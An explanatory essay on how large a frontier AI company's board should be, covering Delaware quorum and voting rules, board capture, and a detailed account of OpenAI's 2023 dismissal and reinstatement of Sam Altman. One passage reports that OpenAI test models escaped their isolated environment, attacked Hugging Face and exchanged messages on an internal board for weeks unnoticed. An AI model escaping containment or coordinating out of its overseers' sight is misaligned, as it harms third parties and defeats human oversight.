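# How Large Should a Frontier AI Company's Board Be?

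## What a board decides, and why its size matters at an AI company

A board of directors is the group that holds final authority over a corporation's affairs. Directors meet from time to time and vote, while executives and their staff run the company day to day. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* is the state law that applies to both OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Under it, the board either manages the company itself or directs the people who do. It allows a board of one person and sets no upper limit, so each company chooses its own number.

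The board's most visible power is to hire and dismiss the chief executive. *The Delaware Way*, the State of Delaware's plain-language guide to the law, also lists long-term plans and strategy among the board's decisions. Some major transactions, such as mergers, need approval from both the board and the stockholders. Directors also oversee risk. They must make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the law, and they must monitor whether senior managers follow those policies. A board can delegate much of this work to a committee of its members, which may then use most of the board's powers.

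Stockholders generally cannot overrule a board decision they dislike, but they can usually replace the directors. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023), a practice note for lawyers, treats management by directors rather than stockholders as a basic principle of Delaware law.

### Who elects directors, and whom directors serve

In an ordinary company the stockholders elect the board, usually with one vote per share. With a few exceptions, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove any director without giving a reason. Directors owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. The duty of loyalty forbids them to put a personal interest ahead of the company's, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. Delaware courts enforce the duty of care only against gross negligence because, as the State of Delaware explains, stockholders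 would not want directors to fear a lawsuit over every risky decision made in good faith.

Nasdaq (2009) defines a controlled company as a listed company in which one holder or group has more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors, and exempts such companies from most of its rules on independent directors. The main example among AI companies is SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A*, a filing for its share offering, that Elon Musk could elect a majority of the board through its Class B shares and the rest through the combined vote of both share classes. Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, and Fortune (2026) reported that he controls their vote.

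The exemption matters because listed companies otherwise need a majority of independent directors. An independent director is not an executive and has no material tie to the company, so whether someone qualifies can depend on who judges the tie. OpenAI's for-profit arm promised an independent majority in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement under which the state let OpenAI restructure, but its own board determines which directors qualify. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, points out that two recently appointed directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that OpenAI profiles on its website as customers. These ties don't prove bias, but they show how a director could pass the board's test and still have a reason to stay on good terms with management. Even a director with no ties may defer to executives.

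Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Stockholders elect a PBC's directors, as in any other for-profit company, but the directors have a wider duty. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires them to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in the company's charter.

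In practice, the wider duty gives directors more freedom than obligation. A director satisfies it with any informed and disinterested decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. The intended beneficiaries cannot sue to enforce it. Only stockholders can, and they must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. The first ruling on how the duty applies when control of a PBC is sold came in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that the court refused to apply the usual rule, under which directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. PBC directors may therefore accept a lower price for the sake of the mission, but very little forces them to, so it matters more who the directors are.

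A nonprofit has no stockholders. In some nonprofits, voting members elect the board. In others, including many hospitals, the sitting directors choose their successors. OpenAI combines a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, with a PBC, OpenAI Group. The Foundation owns only about a quarter of OpenAI Group, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. But it also holds a special class of stock that gives its board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and the power to remove them. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public it exists to benefit. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes a comparable power at Anthropic, where a trust elects a majority of the company's directors.

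### Two claims about size

The trade-off over board size involves two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a few people can change how a small board votes. On a board of three, anyone who persuades, pressures or replaces two directors has a majority.

The other claim is that a large board stalls, meaning that it fails to decide in time, or leaves the decision to management, because its members cannot or do not act together. Delaware law is one source of delay. Unless its charter or bylaws forbid it, a board can act without a meeting, but only if every director consents in writing. Each added director is one more person whose failure to reply would force the board to meet.

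Either failure can occur at either size. A board of five stalls if its members habitually wait for the chief executive's view, and a board of fifteen offers no resistance to a stockholder who picks all fifteen. Adding seats raises the number of votes needed to misuse the board's power, but it also raises the number that conscientious directors need to stop a dangerous product or dismiss a chief executive who has misled them.

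People sometimes confuse these complaints with a different one about the quality of a board's judgement. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and the company reinstated him days later, the new board had three members. MacLellan (2023), in *3 problems with the new OpenAI board*, quoted Patricia Lenkov, a recruiter of directors, who thought it too small because good governance needs several voices to offer counterpoints and reduce groupthink. This concern applies even if the directors are honest and nobody has captured them, because all three can still overlook the same thing.

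### Capture, and majority decisions that are not capture

Capture occurs when a person or group gains reliable control of enough directors to decide the board's votes, contrary to the board's duty. It can come from the chief executive, investors, founders, or a faction of directors, and the number of seats may not matter equally in each case.

A chief executive has at most one vote on the board, but gains influence by supplying most of what directors know about the company, suggesting candidates for empty seats, and working with directors over years. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's officers, though it also expects them to review that information critically. Adding seats gives a chief executive more people to win over. But the added seats are a much weaker check if the chief executive has a say in who fills them, and they may even weaken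 oversight if a larger group leaves more of the work to management.

Board size may hardly affect the power of investors and founders. Musk's power to elect SpaceX's directors would be the same with five seats or fifty. Investors without a majority of the shares can bargain for similar power, as the facts of *Drakes Landing* show. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, was running short of cash at the start of 2025. Two existing lenders, which held about a quarter of its common stock, offered a rescue. In return they received the right to name seven directors, who would make up a majority of the board, and a veto over several matters, including the board's size. MPower could then no longer add seats to outvote them unless they consented.

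Board size matters most directly when a faction of directors seeks a majority, because the faction has to win those votes from its colleagues. It may not need an outside backer or any stock.

An unwelcome vote is not necessarily a case of capture. Under Delaware's business judgement rule, a court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out badly, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and acted with care and in good faith. If most of them did have a conflict, the court will generally require them to show that the transaction was entirely fair to the company. Dismissing a chief executive is an ordinary use of a board's power, and MacLellan's description of Altman's dismissal as a failed coup does not settle whether those directors acted against their duty. The MPower deal was also lawful. The lenders' designees stood aside, a committee of three independent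 directors approved the financing, and the court dismissed the stockholders' suit. A majority obtained through such a deal becomes capture only if its directors then vote against their duty. The same is true of a founder's control of a listed company, which investors can read about before they buy shares.

A captured board can still pass the legal test. A director who sides with the chief executive out of friendship or habit may have no conflict that a stockholder could prove in court, and a board full of such directors would keep the protection of the business judgement rule. A more telling sign of capture is probably that the same directors back the same person on unrelated questions, whatever the facts.

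### Deciding about a dangerous model

The board of a frontier AI company, meaning one that builds the most capable models, can face a dangerous question with less time to decide than most boards usually have. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. OpenAI confirmed the finding on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, which says that with the right tools and access, the model could discover unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that within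 days, about a month after the first determination, OpenAI was giving the model to selected customers with added safeguards. On September 28 the company delayed the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over security concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI's new AI tool was too capable. Now its release is delayed*.

Directors who have to judge such a release have no definitive answer to consult. Discussing the September delay in an NPR interview, transcribed in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), former OpenAI director Helen Toner said that there is no settled science for developing these systems safely. Companies have some evidence that a new model might be fine and some that it might be a problem, and each weighs that evidence slightly differently, with competitors close behind.

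Most of that evidence also reaches directors through the managers they oversee. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's AI agents had been exchanging messages on an internal board since May, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were behind the attack. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the directors responsible for safety about the earlier failures. Those directors work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have staff of their own. Adding directors would not by itself have fixed this, because a larger board given the same briefing knows no more unless some of its members have the expertise to ask what the briefing left out.

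These directors also serve a purpose wider than profit. On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's board may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the stockholders' financial interests. Much might depend on such decisions. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He stressed that these were subjective beliefs and not the output of a model.

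Christiano also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which the OpenAI Foundation says "provides governance over safety and security practices across all of OpenAI". Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the committee can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He also testified that the company had not pushed back.

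## How many directors it takes to carry or block a decision

Under the default rule in the Delaware Code, a board can take valid decisions only if a majority of the total number of directors attends the meeting. This minimum is called a quorum. A decision then needs the votes of a majority of those present. The bylaws can lower the quorum to as little as one third of the total, unless the charter provides otherwise, and either document can raise the quorum or the number of votes needed. Delaware amended its corporation law in 2026, but none of the three changes that the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2026) describes in *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* affects these rules.

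### Counting the votes

If all n seats on a board are filled and every director attends, a decision needs floor(n/2) + 1 votes, where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. A board of nine therefore needs five votes. If only q directors attend, and q is enough for a quorum, a decision needs floor(q/2) + 1 votes. The default quorum for nine seats is five, so if only five directors attend, three can carry a decision. With a one-third quorum, three directors can meet and two can decide. The smallest group of directors whose votes are enough to carry a decision is called a minimal winning coalition.

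Opponents block a decision by leaving its supporters short of a majority. When every director is present, this takes half the board, rounded up.

| Seats | Votes to carry, all present | Votes to block, all present | Default quorum | Votes to carry at default quorum | Votes to block at default quorum | Lowest quorum bylaws can set | Votes to carry at lowest quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
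| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 11 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |

Poor attendance can let as few directors carry a decision on a large board as on a small one. When eight directors of a fifteen-seat board attend, five votes carry a decision, the same as on a nine-seat board with full attendance. If the quorum is one-third and only five directors attend, three votes are enough, as on a full board of five.

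A coalition this small succeeds only if the other directors stay away, and it can't keep them away by meeting in secret. Laster (2020) explains in *Applied Energetics, Inc. v. George Farley* that every director is entitled to know when the board is meeting. A court can invalidate what a secret or improperly announced meeting decides, because the absent directors might have changed the others' minds. Directors cannot send someone to vote for them, but they can attend by telephone or video. The danger of a small coalition deciding for the board is greatest where the bylaws allow meetings at short notice, or where some directors have lost interest.

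Opponents may help a decision pass by attending the meeting. If three of nine directors favour a decision and two opponents join them, the five make a quorum and the decision passes by three votes to two. If one opponent had stayed away, the board could not have acted without a quorum.

Committees can make the deciding group even smaller. A committee may have just one member, and its default quorum is a majority of the members then serving. On a committee of three, two directors who meet and agree can use whatever power the board has delegated to the committee, even if the full board has fifteen members. In companies formed since July 1996, a committee cannot approve a merger or any other transaction that the law requires stockholders to approve, and it cannot change the bylaws.

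### Even numbers and ties

Boards of six and seven both need four votes to carry a decision at full attendance, so a seventh seat gives no extra protection against a faction that wants to push something through. It does raise the number of votes needed to block a decision from three to four. The votes needed to carry and the votes needed to block always add up to one more than the number of directors, so each new seat raises only one of them. Going from five seats to six, for example, raises the votes needed to carry from three to four, while three votes can still block.

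On a board of six, a three–three tie defeats a proposal because half is not a majority. Three directors can therefore stop the release of an AI model if managers need the board's approval, but it takes four if managers may release the model unless the board objects. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the second kind of power, so under the default voting rule a tied vote would not halt a release.

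Abstaining doesn't help break a tie. The law requires a majority of the directors present, not of the votes cast, so a director who attends and abstains has the same effect as one who votes no. If five directors attend and two vote yes, one votes no and two abstain, the proposal fails.

A charter can prevent some ties by giving one director extra votes, but the number of seats then no longer shows how power is distributed. If one director on a board of five has three votes and the others have one each, a majority is four of the seven votes. The director with three votes needs only one ally, while the other four must all agree to outvote that director.

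When a board is in a lasting deadlock, the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* lets a stockholder ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to appoint a custodian to continue the business. The stockholder must show that the directors' division is causing or threatening irreparable injury, and that the stockholders cannot end it themselves. This may keep a divided company running, but it is a poor way to make urgent decisions, such as whether to start selling a model next week.

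### Empty seats

Delaware courts calculate the default quorum from all of a board's seats, including empty ones. Applied Energetics, a small defence company, had a three-seat board, and by February 2016 every director except George Farley had resigned. Farley then issued himself 25 million shares and set himself a salary of $150,000 a year. Laster, a judge of the Court of Chancery, held both actions invalid because a three-seat board needs two directors for a quorum. The court kept the power to validate them later.

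Farley had acted by written consent and argued that it was unanimous because no other director was left. Laster rejected the argument because enough directors must sign to form a quorum. Written consent lets a board skip a meeting when everyone already agrees, but the last few directors can't use it to avoid filling the empty seats. The opinion cites a 1946 case with less extreme numbers. A company with ten board seats had only seven directors, and four of them met and issued shares. Four is a majority of seven, but a ten-seat board needs six directors for a quorum, so the court invalidated the share issuance.

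Vacancies make a board's decisions both easier to carry and easier to block. On a nine-seat board with two vacancies, the quorum stays at five, but the votes needed at full attendance fall from five to four. With four vacancies, three votes carry a decision, but all five remaining directors must attend, so any one of them can stop the board from acting by staying away. With five vacancies, the remaining four directors lack a quorum and can do almost nothing, even if they agree.

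A board without a quorum can still appoint new directors. Unless the charter or bylaws provide otherwise, a majority of the directors still in office can fill empty seats, and so can a sole remaining director. Farley could lawfully have appointed a colleague and then held a meeting, but Farley said at least six people turned down the offer. The law puts some limit on this power, which is valuable to anyone who outlasts the other directors. If the directors in office make up less than half the board, holders of 10% of the voting stock can ask the court to order an election.

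A company can also abolish the empty seats. Applied Energetics apparently cut its board from six seats to three in 2012, when resignations left three directors. With six seats, those three would have been one short of a quorum.

### Conflicts of interest

A director with a personal stake in a transaction still counts towards the quorum. But one way to protect the transaction from a later lawsuit is to have it approved by a majority of all the disinterested directors then serving, including any who are absent. If four of nine directors have a conflict, three of the other five must approve. If five have a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must decide, and two votes may be enough. Delaware rewrote these rules in 2025, and its Supreme Court upheld the new version in February 2026, according to JD Supra's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments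 to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026).

Recusals concentrate power in the directors who remain, so it matters who decides which directors have a conflict. At a listed company, the law presumes a director is disinterested if the board has found that director independent under the stock exchange's rules and the director is not a party to the deal. A challenger needs substantial and specific facts to overcome the presumption.

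In an ordinary vote, a director who does not vote can still change the result by choosing whether to leave the meeting. Suppose seven directors attend and two have reasons not to vote. If those two stay and abstain, four of the other five must vote yes. If they leave before the vote, only five directors are present and, on the wording of the statute, three yes votes are enough.

### How two resignations can shift control

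Liquid Audio, a company that sold software for distributing music online, had five directors in 2002. MM Companies, an investor that had been trying to gain control of it for more than a year, was about to win two of the seats. *MM Companies, Inc. v. Liquid Audio, Inc.* (Holland, 2003) recounts that the existing directors feared two of the three remaining incumbents would resign rather than serve with MM's nominees. One resignation would leave the board tied two to two, and a second would give MM's nominees a two-to-one majority.

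Under Delaware's default rules, a five-seat board has a quorum of three, so the last incumbent could prevent ordinary meetings by staying away. But MM's two directors would be a majority of the three in office, and could fill both empty seats with allies even without a quorum. MM would have won two of the five seats but would then hold four, without another stockholder vote.

The incumbents responded by adding two seats and filling them before the election, which would leave them ahead five to two. Control would now shift after four of their directors resigned, instead of two. In general, if the larger side has a directors and the smaller has b, then a − b resignations from the larger side produce a tie, and one more gives the smaller side the majority.

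MM had also tried to use board size, by proposing to add four seats for its own candidates to the original five. With its two other nominees, that would have given it six of nine seats. The stockholders elected the two nominees but rejected the extra seats. Delaware's Supreme Court then ruled against the incumbents' own expansion because its main purpose was to stop stockholders from voting effectively. The expansion would have protected the incumbents' majority, but directors who add seats during a contested election risk having a court undo the change.

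### Who can remove a director

In a stock corporation, a majority of directors cannot strengthen its position by expelling the minority. Apart from a court, only stockholders can dismiss a director, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* explains. In 2010, the Court of Chancery struck down a proposed bylaw that would have reduced the size of a board, after a challenge under the removal rule. A court can remove a director only after a conviction or a judgement for disloyalty connected with the director's duties, and only if the director acted in bad faith and removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm.

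A company's bylaws cannot require more than the usual majority of the voting shares to remove a director. The Court of Chancery struck down a bylaw that did so at Nutrisystem, a diet company, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *Frechter v. Zier* (2017) describes. But a majority cannot always remove a director. On a staggered board, whose directors face election in different years, stockholders can remove a director only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. If one class of stock elects its own director, only that class can vote to remove the director without cause. At companies that let stockholders put all their votes on one candidate, a minority large enough to elect a director can usually keep that director in office.

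Nonprofits can work differently. In Delaware they are organized as nonstock corporations, which have members instead of stockholders. The charter can set a quorum below one third of the board, or give the board's management powers to someone else. Under the Delaware Code's *Formation*, if neither the charter nor the bylaws define the members, they are the people entitled to elect the board. In some nonprofits the directors are the only members, so they elect and remove one another. This was the case under the bylaws filed with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017).

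When a nonprofit's directors are also its only members, a majority of them can expel the rest, which a majority of a stock corporation's board cannot do. They may not even need a meeting. Directors acting as a board must be unanimous to decide in writing, but members need only as many signatures as the votes that would carry the decision if everyone attended. Unless the charter forbids it, they can do this without prior notice. On a board of seven, the minimal winning coalition of four could therefore take over the board by signing a written consent to remove the other three.

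### Supermajorities and higher quorums

A company can guard against narrow majorities by requiring more votes for certain decisions. If the rule is two thirds of all directors, a board of nine needs six votes to act, and four directors can block. A board of seven needs five votes, and three can block. A board of five needs four, and two can block. On boards of three or six the rule changes nothing, because the smallest simple majority is already two thirds.

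Court documents from Musk's lawsuit indicate that bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two thirds of OpenAI Group's nonemployee directors to dismiss the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026). If there were seven such directors, a chief executive could keep the job with three dependable allies, rather than the four needed under a simple majority rule. The nonprofit's board could still remove those allies under the powers set out in the California Attorney General's memorandum.

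Raising the quorum also makes decisions harder to carry and easier to block. If a nine-seat board raises its quorum from five to seven, the minimum number of votes needed to carry a decision rises from three to four, and the number of directors who can prevent a meeting by staying away falls from five to three. By contrast, a two-thirds voting rule at least makes opponents attend and vote no or openly abstain.

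If the charter lets directors amend the bylaws and a simple majority is enough to do so, five of nine directors could delete a bylaw that requires six votes and then act with five. A supermajority rule therefore needs its own protection, such as a requirement that the same supermajority approve any change to it.

Delaware lets a board adopt emergency bylaws under which the directors who attend a meeting form a quorum, even if only one attends. The statute covers attacks on the United States, nuclear disasters, epidemics and any "other similar emergency condition", but it does not mention dangerous AI systems. So a company that might have to decide within hours whether to shut down a model would be safer with an ordinary quorum that its directors can reliably meet.

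## How four directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, and how the board was replaced

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Four days later OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of those four directors left the board. These events are an unusually well-documented test of the claim that a few people can change how a small board votes.

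OpenAI then had a single board, which ran the nonprofit and through it controlled the for-profit business. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in that business (MacLellan, *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, 2023), but no investor had a vote on the board. Investors could therefore do little to remove directors whose decisions they disliked (Fortune, 2023).

### From nine directors to six

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reconstructs the board's history from tax filings and archived web pages. The board began in December 2015 with two directors, Altman and Elon Musk, and had nine by 2021. Three of the nine resigned in 2023. Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, left in January, citing possible conflicts with his investments. Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, left in March, and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left in July to run for president.

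Three of the remaining six worked at OpenAI: Altman, board chairman Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

These six could not agree on replacements. Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in the New York Times that November that the directors vetted four candidates for one seat and reached a stalemate, which further divided Altman and Brockman from the rest of the board. The TBPN Digest (2025), a much weaker source, blames Altman and Brockman for repeatedly blocking candidates who were concerned with safety.

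Altman and Brockman could not have kept the seat empty with two votes out of six. Under the bylaws OpenAI adopted in 2016, a majority of the directors present could elect a new one, so the other four could have filled the seat if they had agreed. Either at least one of the four sided with Altman and Brockman on the candidates, or the four didn't want to outvote their chairman and chief executive. The board stalled at six members for months.

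### What the bylaws allowed

Under the bylaws that OpenAI filed with California, the directors were also the nonprofit's only members, and a majority of them could remove a fellow director by written consent without notice. As members, they had the exclusive right to elect directors, set the number of seats and amend the bylaws. The charter filed four weeks before the bylaws took effect states that OpenAI has no members, which a removed director might have used to challenge the removal in court.

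The bylaws also limited the board to seven seats. A board of nine would have exceeded that limit, so OpenAI had probably amended the bylaws by 2021 and may have changed other terms too. The rest of this account assumes that the voting rules stayed the same.

Dismissing the chief executive was a decision for the board, and the rules for board decisions were stricter. Any two directors could call a special meeting, but they had to give every director 48 hours' notice by telephone or electronic message. The board could act without a meeting only if every director signed the decision. Four directors who wanted to surprise Altman therefore had to remove him and Brockman from the board first, which they could do by signing as members. The four would then be the whole board and could dismiss Altman with their own signatures.

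*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports from court exhibits that Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley signed a document on November 16 ending Altman's employment. Under the 2016 terms, those signatures could have replaced a board meeting only if Altman and Brockman were already off the board.

The four could also have formed a quorum at a meeting without Altman or Brockman, because OpenAI's bylaws required only a majority of the directors in office, which was four out of six. Under Delaware's default rule, which counts all authorised seats, they would have needed a fifth director if the board still had nine seats.

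### What the directors knew

Most of the sworn evidence about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit in which Musk accused Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of abandoning the nonprofit's mission. The trial ended on May 18, 2026. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and threw out the case. The jury did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune (2026). The verdict also did not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman. Musk said he would appeal, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

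In a deposition on October 1, 2025, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He said removal was not feasible at first, so he waited until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after a rapid series of departures. This is direct evidence for the small-board claim, because Sutskever wanted to dismiss the chief executive, considered the likely votes, and waited for the board to shrink.

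Although the announcement was sudden, directors had begun discussing Altman's removal earlier that autumn, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023). Sutskever testified that either the three outside directors or D'Angelo alone asked him for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also wrote a similar memo criticising Brockman. He sent the memo about Altman only to the three outside directors, by disappearing email. Sutskever said that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

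Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The memo named other people the directors could interview. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people described in it, and he did not recall the directors discussing whether to speak to them. Asked why he had not checked with them, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He said that, in hindsight, he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge in such matters.

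The outside directors had their own concerns. In video testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Toner testified that Sutskever and Murati had added materially to the board's existing concerns about deceit and resistance to oversight, according to Field. Murati gave similar evidence, including her concern that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). But because Sutskever relied heavily on what Murati gave him, his memo and her testimony shouldn't count as two independent sources.

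In October 2023 Toner published a paper that Altman thought was critical of OpenAI and too kind to its rival Anthropic. Metz and colleagues report that senior leaders, including Sutskever, then discussed whether to remove her from the board. Sutskever testified that at one point he had expressed support for her removal or departure. His vote, with Altman's and Brockman's, would have made three, one short of the four needed. Within weeks Sutskever instead joined Toner, D'Angelo and McCauley in a four-vote majority against Altman.

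### The dismissal

The four had no votes to spare. If Sutskever had sided with Altman and Brockman instead, the resulting tie would have defeated the proposal.

On Friday, November 17, Sutskever read Altman a statement over a video call. According to the public announcement, quoted in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (Tsai, 2023), the directors dismissed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They named Murati interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman and director at a meeting to which they had not invited him, but offered to let him keep his job. He resigned from the company that day.

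### How the directors lost control

Within hours, OpenAI's executives confronted the directors on a video call. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told them they were endangering the company and so violating their responsibilities. Metz and colleagues report that Toner disagreed, arguing that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner putting it even more bluntly, and testified that he definitely did not agree at that point. The four directors had agreed to dismiss Altman, but not on how much damage they would accept to keep him out.

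Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday the directors had agreed in principle to step down, but would not formally resign and were still vetting possible successors. Altman was open to returning but wanted existing directors to leave. Sutskever testified that the directors also held a call with Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was very unhappy about the idea and the other directors were more supportive, but practical obstacles quickly ended the talks.

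Texts presented at the trial show that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had a say in the negotiations, though neither had a vote. On Sunday, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to a "configuration". Altman and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it wouldn't work. Early on Monday, Murati wrote that the directors still wanted Altman out and would install a new chief executive that night. They chose Emmett Shear, a founder of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati, who was by then helping Altman return.

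Nadella then offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees into a new Microsoft subsidiary led by Altman and Brockman, which made a threat to resign far more credible. Employees signed a letter, with Murati's name first, saying they might quit and join the subsidiary unless the directors resigned and reinstated the two men. More than nine in ten signed. Fortune counted more than 700 signatures from about 750 employees on November 20, and Field gives a later total of more than 750, from a workforce that Metz and colleagues put at 800.

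Sutskever signed too. On Sunday, at OpenAI's office, Brockman's wife, Anna, had urged him to change course. At 5:15 on Monday morning, he posted that he deeply regretted taking part in the board's actions. He later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal and had not been worried about losing his own stake in the company.

Even then, three of the directors had enough votes to refuse to reinstate Altman. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were a majority. Under the 2016 bylaws, those three could have removed Sutskever and filled the empty seats with people who agreed with them. But they could not make the employees stay, and without its researchers the company they controlled could have done little to advance its mission and would have been worth little to anyone.

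Late on Tuesday, November 21, the two sides reached a deal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman and Brockman returned to the company but did not regain their board seats. The deal replaced the majority that had dismissed Altman, and any two of the board's three members could now carry a decision. When OpenAI made the board official later that month, it also gave Microsoft a non-voting seat, as Laird (2023) reported in *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*.

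The dismissal does not look like capture. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, testified that a nonprofit's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission. The reversal looks more like capture, because a dismissed chief executive and an investor without a vote helped decide who would sit on the board. Whether it became capture depends on how the new directors voted, which the terms of the deal alone do not show.

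### Whether the board was too small

Governance experts quickly criticised the board's size. Laurie Yoler, an investor who had served on the boards of more than 25 Silicon Valley companies, told MacLellan that companies always do better with a larger board that brings a mix of experience. That is a strong claim, and Yoler's examples, such as handling big partners and employee problems, concern directors' knowledge more than their number. The three-person replacement board was also criticised for its size.

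Loeber argues more specifically that the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had remained or been suitably replaced. The vote count supports this only in part. Four votes are still a majority on a board of seven, so the four directors could have outvoted Altman, Brockman and one ally if they had held together. Altman would have needed two allies besides Brockman, making a board of eight, on which a majority is five. A single extra director could still have mattered by changing someone's mind or warning Altman.

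Metz and colleagues report that in 2021 a senior scientist who later helped found Anthropic went to the board with other researchers and tried, unsuccessfully, to push Altman out. OpenAI had eight or nine directors at about that time. Anthropic denies that its founders tried to oust Altman when they left, and the complaints and the people judging them were different from those in 2023, so the episode is only weak evidence that a larger board protected him.

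Ram Mohan, in *OpenAI storm*, blames the board's composition. He argues that a small board can act sensibly, and that the mistake was to leave Microsoft without a seat. A Microsoft director could have told the others how the company's largest investor would react. But Microsoft would have held one vote of seven, and the four would still have had a majority. They also kept their plans from the board's chairman, so they might well have kept them from Microsoft's director. OpenAI had left investors off the board to protect the nonprofit from commercial influence, and a Microsoft seat would have weakened that protection.

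Glass Lewis (2023), a firm that advises investors on corporate governance, noted that the board was small but put more weight on its narrow skills. The directors knew a lot about the risks of new technology but seemed oblivious to what motivated employees and investors. Sutskever's surprise at the employees' reaction supports this assessment. One director who had been through a contested change of chief executive might have filled that gap, which five more specialists in AI risk would not have done.

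INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* traces the crisis to the people who designed the board. OpenAI's founders sat on it as they drifted apart, which left the outside directors to choose between them. The article adds that no six people could have the range of experience needed to decide how fast AI should develop for the benefit of humanity. It says governments or the industry as a whole should decide that, so this is hardly an argument for a larger board.

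The strongest evidence is for poor preparation. In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI's summary, published in March 2024, says the old board acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require removal. The directors fired him on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. They did not expect the firing to destabilise the company. WilmerHale found that they acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

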